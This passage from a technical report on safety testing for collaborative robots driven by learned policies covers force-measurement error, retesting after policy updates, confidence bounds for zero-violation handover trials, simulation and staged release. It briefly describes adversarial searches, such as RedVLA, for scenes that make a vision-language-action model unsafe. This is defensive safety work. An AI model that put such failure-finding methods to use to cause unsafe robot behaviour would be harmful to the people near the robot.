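A fixed device measures a higher force than the robot would exert on a hand that can move away. For a 12-kilogram arm, the measured force is about four and a half times as high, according to the collision model. ISO/PAS 5672 therefore allows testers to measure impacts with a movable device, or with a fixed one if they convert the readings.

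The specification has gaps that matter for care and home robots. It covers only professional use. It also excludes friction, shearing and falls, so a robot that drags its forearm up under someone's armpits could pass every test in it.

### Errors in the readings

Measuring devices from different makers give different results for the same impact. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) found an average difference of 5% in peak force between three devices. Mounting a device on springs instead of a rigid base had a larger effect, lowering the reading by up to 18.7%. With an error that large, a true impact of 320 N would be measured as 260 N and pass the 280 N limit.

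Impact force also varies between repeated tests at the same speed. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s, with an average force of 98 N and a standard deviation of 44 N. The paper attributes the spread to whether the robot hit the device centrally and when it received the stop command. If the readings followed a bell curve, about one in six exceeded the 140 N clamping limit. Three impacts in a row would then all have passed more than half the time, so three repeats are too few when readings vary this much.

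The instructions differ on some points. DGUV's sheet specifies a 100 Hz filter, whereas COVR's protocol for mobile platforms specifies 200 Hz and at least 2,000 readings a second, which preserves shorter peaks. DGUV considers the 75 N/mm spring sufficient for most tests if the robot can't reach the head or neck. But IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the German accident insurers' research institute, recommends at least one hard and one soft set-up, because many robots hit with a larger effective mass when the contact is soft. The second measurement takes little extra work, so the builder should make it.

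### What a learned policy changes

COVR's arm protocol assumes a programmed path. The tester moves the robot slowly to the point where it is most likely to trap a hand and installs the measuring device there. A learned policy has no fixed path, so it may approach from another side when a sleeve covers part of the palm. If it chooses its actions partly at random, it may also act differently when the same scene is repeated.

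The builder can measure contact without running the policy, by using a conventional program to drive the arm into the measuring device at the highest speed and force that the safety functions permit. The tester still has to find the posture in which the arm hits hardest. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) maps impact force by distance from the robot's base and height above it, using 27 positions per robot. If every surface that could touch someone passes in the arm's worst posture, the result holds whatever the policy commands. However, the arm may have to run more slowly everywhere to pass.

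Separate tests then run the policy itself with a dummy hand in varied positions and count hard contacts, needless touches, drops and early releases. For mobile platforms, COVR's crush test leaves built-in obstacle avoidance on. The result would be misleading if the obstacle avoidance depended on a learned detector with no safety rating, because the test has to measure what happens when the detector misses someone.

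### When to test again

COVR requires a new validation after any change to the robot's program and recommends locking the controller once the robot has passed. DGUV asks for new measurements after a change of program or parts, and for an inspection every year. It notes that rebuilding, worn joints or brakes, crashes and repairs can alter the forces.

Read literally, these rules would require a full set of contact measurements after every policy update. Repeating the measurements makes sense if the original results depended on the policy's behaviour. If the tester measured at the limits of the safety functions, retraining doesn't change how hard the arm can hit, although an assessor may still insist on new measurements. The table gives one possible way to apply the rules to a learned policy.

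| Change | Contact measurement | Tests of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| New gripper, workpiece or padding | Repeat | Repeat |
| Higher speed or force limit | Repeat | Repeat |
| Retrained policy, same safety settings | Confirm the settings and repeat one contact | Repeat all |
| New kind of request, same software | Repeat if the object has a new shape or weight | Add the new task |
| Moved camera or different lighting | Repeat only if a safety function uses the camera | Repeat |
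| Crash, repair or worn brakes | Repeat a reference contact | Repeat a sample |
| A year without changes | Inspect the robot and test its safety functions | Review the logs |

New requests are easy to overlook because someone can give a vision-language-action model a new task just by asking, which can change the robot's work without changing its program. A policy that keeps learning on site is even harder to test, because the results no longer describe the policy once it changes. The builder should freeze the policy between tested releases.

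### The 360 handovers

Mulkana and colleagues tested their policy on a real UR3e arm with the speed-limiting filter on. Twelve healthy participants held five objects in their palms, in two poses, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force at right angles to the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest typical forces and the cube the lowest.

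These are gentle touches, far below the 50 N threshold used in training. But the force sensor in the robot's wrist took only 250 readings a second, a quarter of DGUV's minimum. In the collision model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, the same as the gap between readings, so the sensor could have missed the top of a sharp peak. It also sat behind the gripper, where it couldn't measure all of the force that stops the gripper's own mass. A standard measuring device wouldn't have resolved these doubts, because the model described in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) starts recording only at 20 N.

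The researchers had told participants to be careful, and some also helped by adjusting their hands to complete the pickup. In 30 separate reaching trials, the gripper stopped within 1 cm of its target only half the time, and its vertical error averaged 4.2 cm. A worker looking the other way wouldn't compensate for such errors.

### What zero violations can show

If each trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

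p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 360 trials, p is 0.83%. At one pickup a minute, that rate would mean a violation about every two hours. The trials can't rule out a rate that high, though they don't show that violations are that common.

The 360 trials weren't independent either, because each participant contributed 30 of them. Someone who always cups their hand adds less information in the thirtieth trial than a new person would in their first. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

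360 / (1 + 29ρ)

where ρ runs from 0, if trials with the same person are no more alike than trials with different people, to 1, if they all turn out the same.

| ρ | Effective trials | Highest violation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0.83% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The value of ρ is unknown but probably above zero, because Mulkana and colleagues report notable differences between participants. In the extreme case, up to about a fifth of people could hold their hands in a way that always leads to a violation, and a group of twelve might still include none of them.

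The analysis may also cover only eight people, not twelve, because the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests (4 and 28 for objects, 1 and 7 for poses) fit eight participants. Eight people would have supplied 240 trials, which would raise the bound from 0.83% to 1.2% even if all the trials were independent.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. To rule out a failure rate of λ, robots must run for about 3/λ hours in total without a failure. For one failure in a million hours, that is the 3 million hours mentioned earlier, which would take one robot running continuously more than 340 years, or a fleet of 500 running 20 hours a day about ten months. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

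### Evidence from fewer hours

A builder can run millions of attempts in simulation at little expense. The builder can then compare the simulated forces with measurements on the real robot, preferably at positions not used to tune the simulator. The team that mapped impact forces kept 16 extra positions per robot for this check. In 2017 DGUV hoped that simulation tools would eventually replace measurement. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218-2 still forbids replacing measurement with simulation, but allows designers to use simulation to identify likely collision points.

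It is reasonable to be cautious about relying only on models or simulations to test a robot. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* used two models to predict the force of 60 impacts. They predicted 175 and 210 N, while the measured average was about 117 N after correction for the extra foam on the measuring device. The paper calls both predictions conservative. But the corrected standard deviation was 53 N, so a reading two standard deviations above the average would be 223 N, higher than either prediction. A simulated hand without fingers would also miss pinches.

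The builder can also search deliberately for failures. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) uses simulated people who behave in ways that expose hazards, and RedVLA searches for scenes in which a vision-language-action model becomes unsafe. The builder can keep each failure as a permanent test for later versions. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak. The failures a search finds, including RedVLA's, don't show how often the robot would fail in normal use.

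Engineers could instead claim reliability only for the protective layer, because they can calculate the failure rate of a rated speed monitor without running the policy for 3 million hours. The calculation assumes correct settings, but IFA reports that many applications exceed the limits unnecessarily because of incorrect safety parameters. The calculation also leaves out harm done at a permitted speed and force, such as giving a toddler bleach or letting go of someone halfway out of a chair.

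Releasing the robot in stages limits the harm it can do while evidence accumulates. It might work first with a dummy hand, then with trained adults at a reduced force limit, and then with ordinary staff for a few hours a day. Even thousands of handovers to these adults without a violation would show little about an 82-year-old with a tremor, and nobody should measure the violation rate for toddlers by trying the robot on them. Tests with a child-sized dummy can at least show whether the robot detects a small person and how hard it would hit one.

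After release, the builder should log near misses, such as forces above half the limit, large corrections by the safety filter and people detected too late for a normal stop. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so logging them reveals a bad update sooner. But nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one injury for a new robot, and the count could also fall because a sensor has stopped detecting them.

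### Acceptance checklist

People should share the robot's space only if all of these statements are true:

- Every hazard on the list has a test, or a written reason why testing is impossible and another measure that controls it.
- The highest reading for each contact, with a margin for measurement error, is within the force and pressure limits at the maximum the safety functions permit.
- The test report names the spring, pad, mounting and filter, so that someone else can repeat the measurement.
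- A trapped person can free themselves, and stopping the robot doesn't make it fall or drop someone.
- The policy has passed a fixed set of dangerous scenes, including in simulation with the safety filter off.
- The test participants and dummies resemble the people who will be there, including any children or frail adults.
- The results give the number of people, trials and violations, and the highest violation rate they can't rule out.
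- The installed policy and safety settings are the versions that passed, and a written list says which changes require new tests.
- A named person reviews the near-miss log and has the authority to take the robot out of service.
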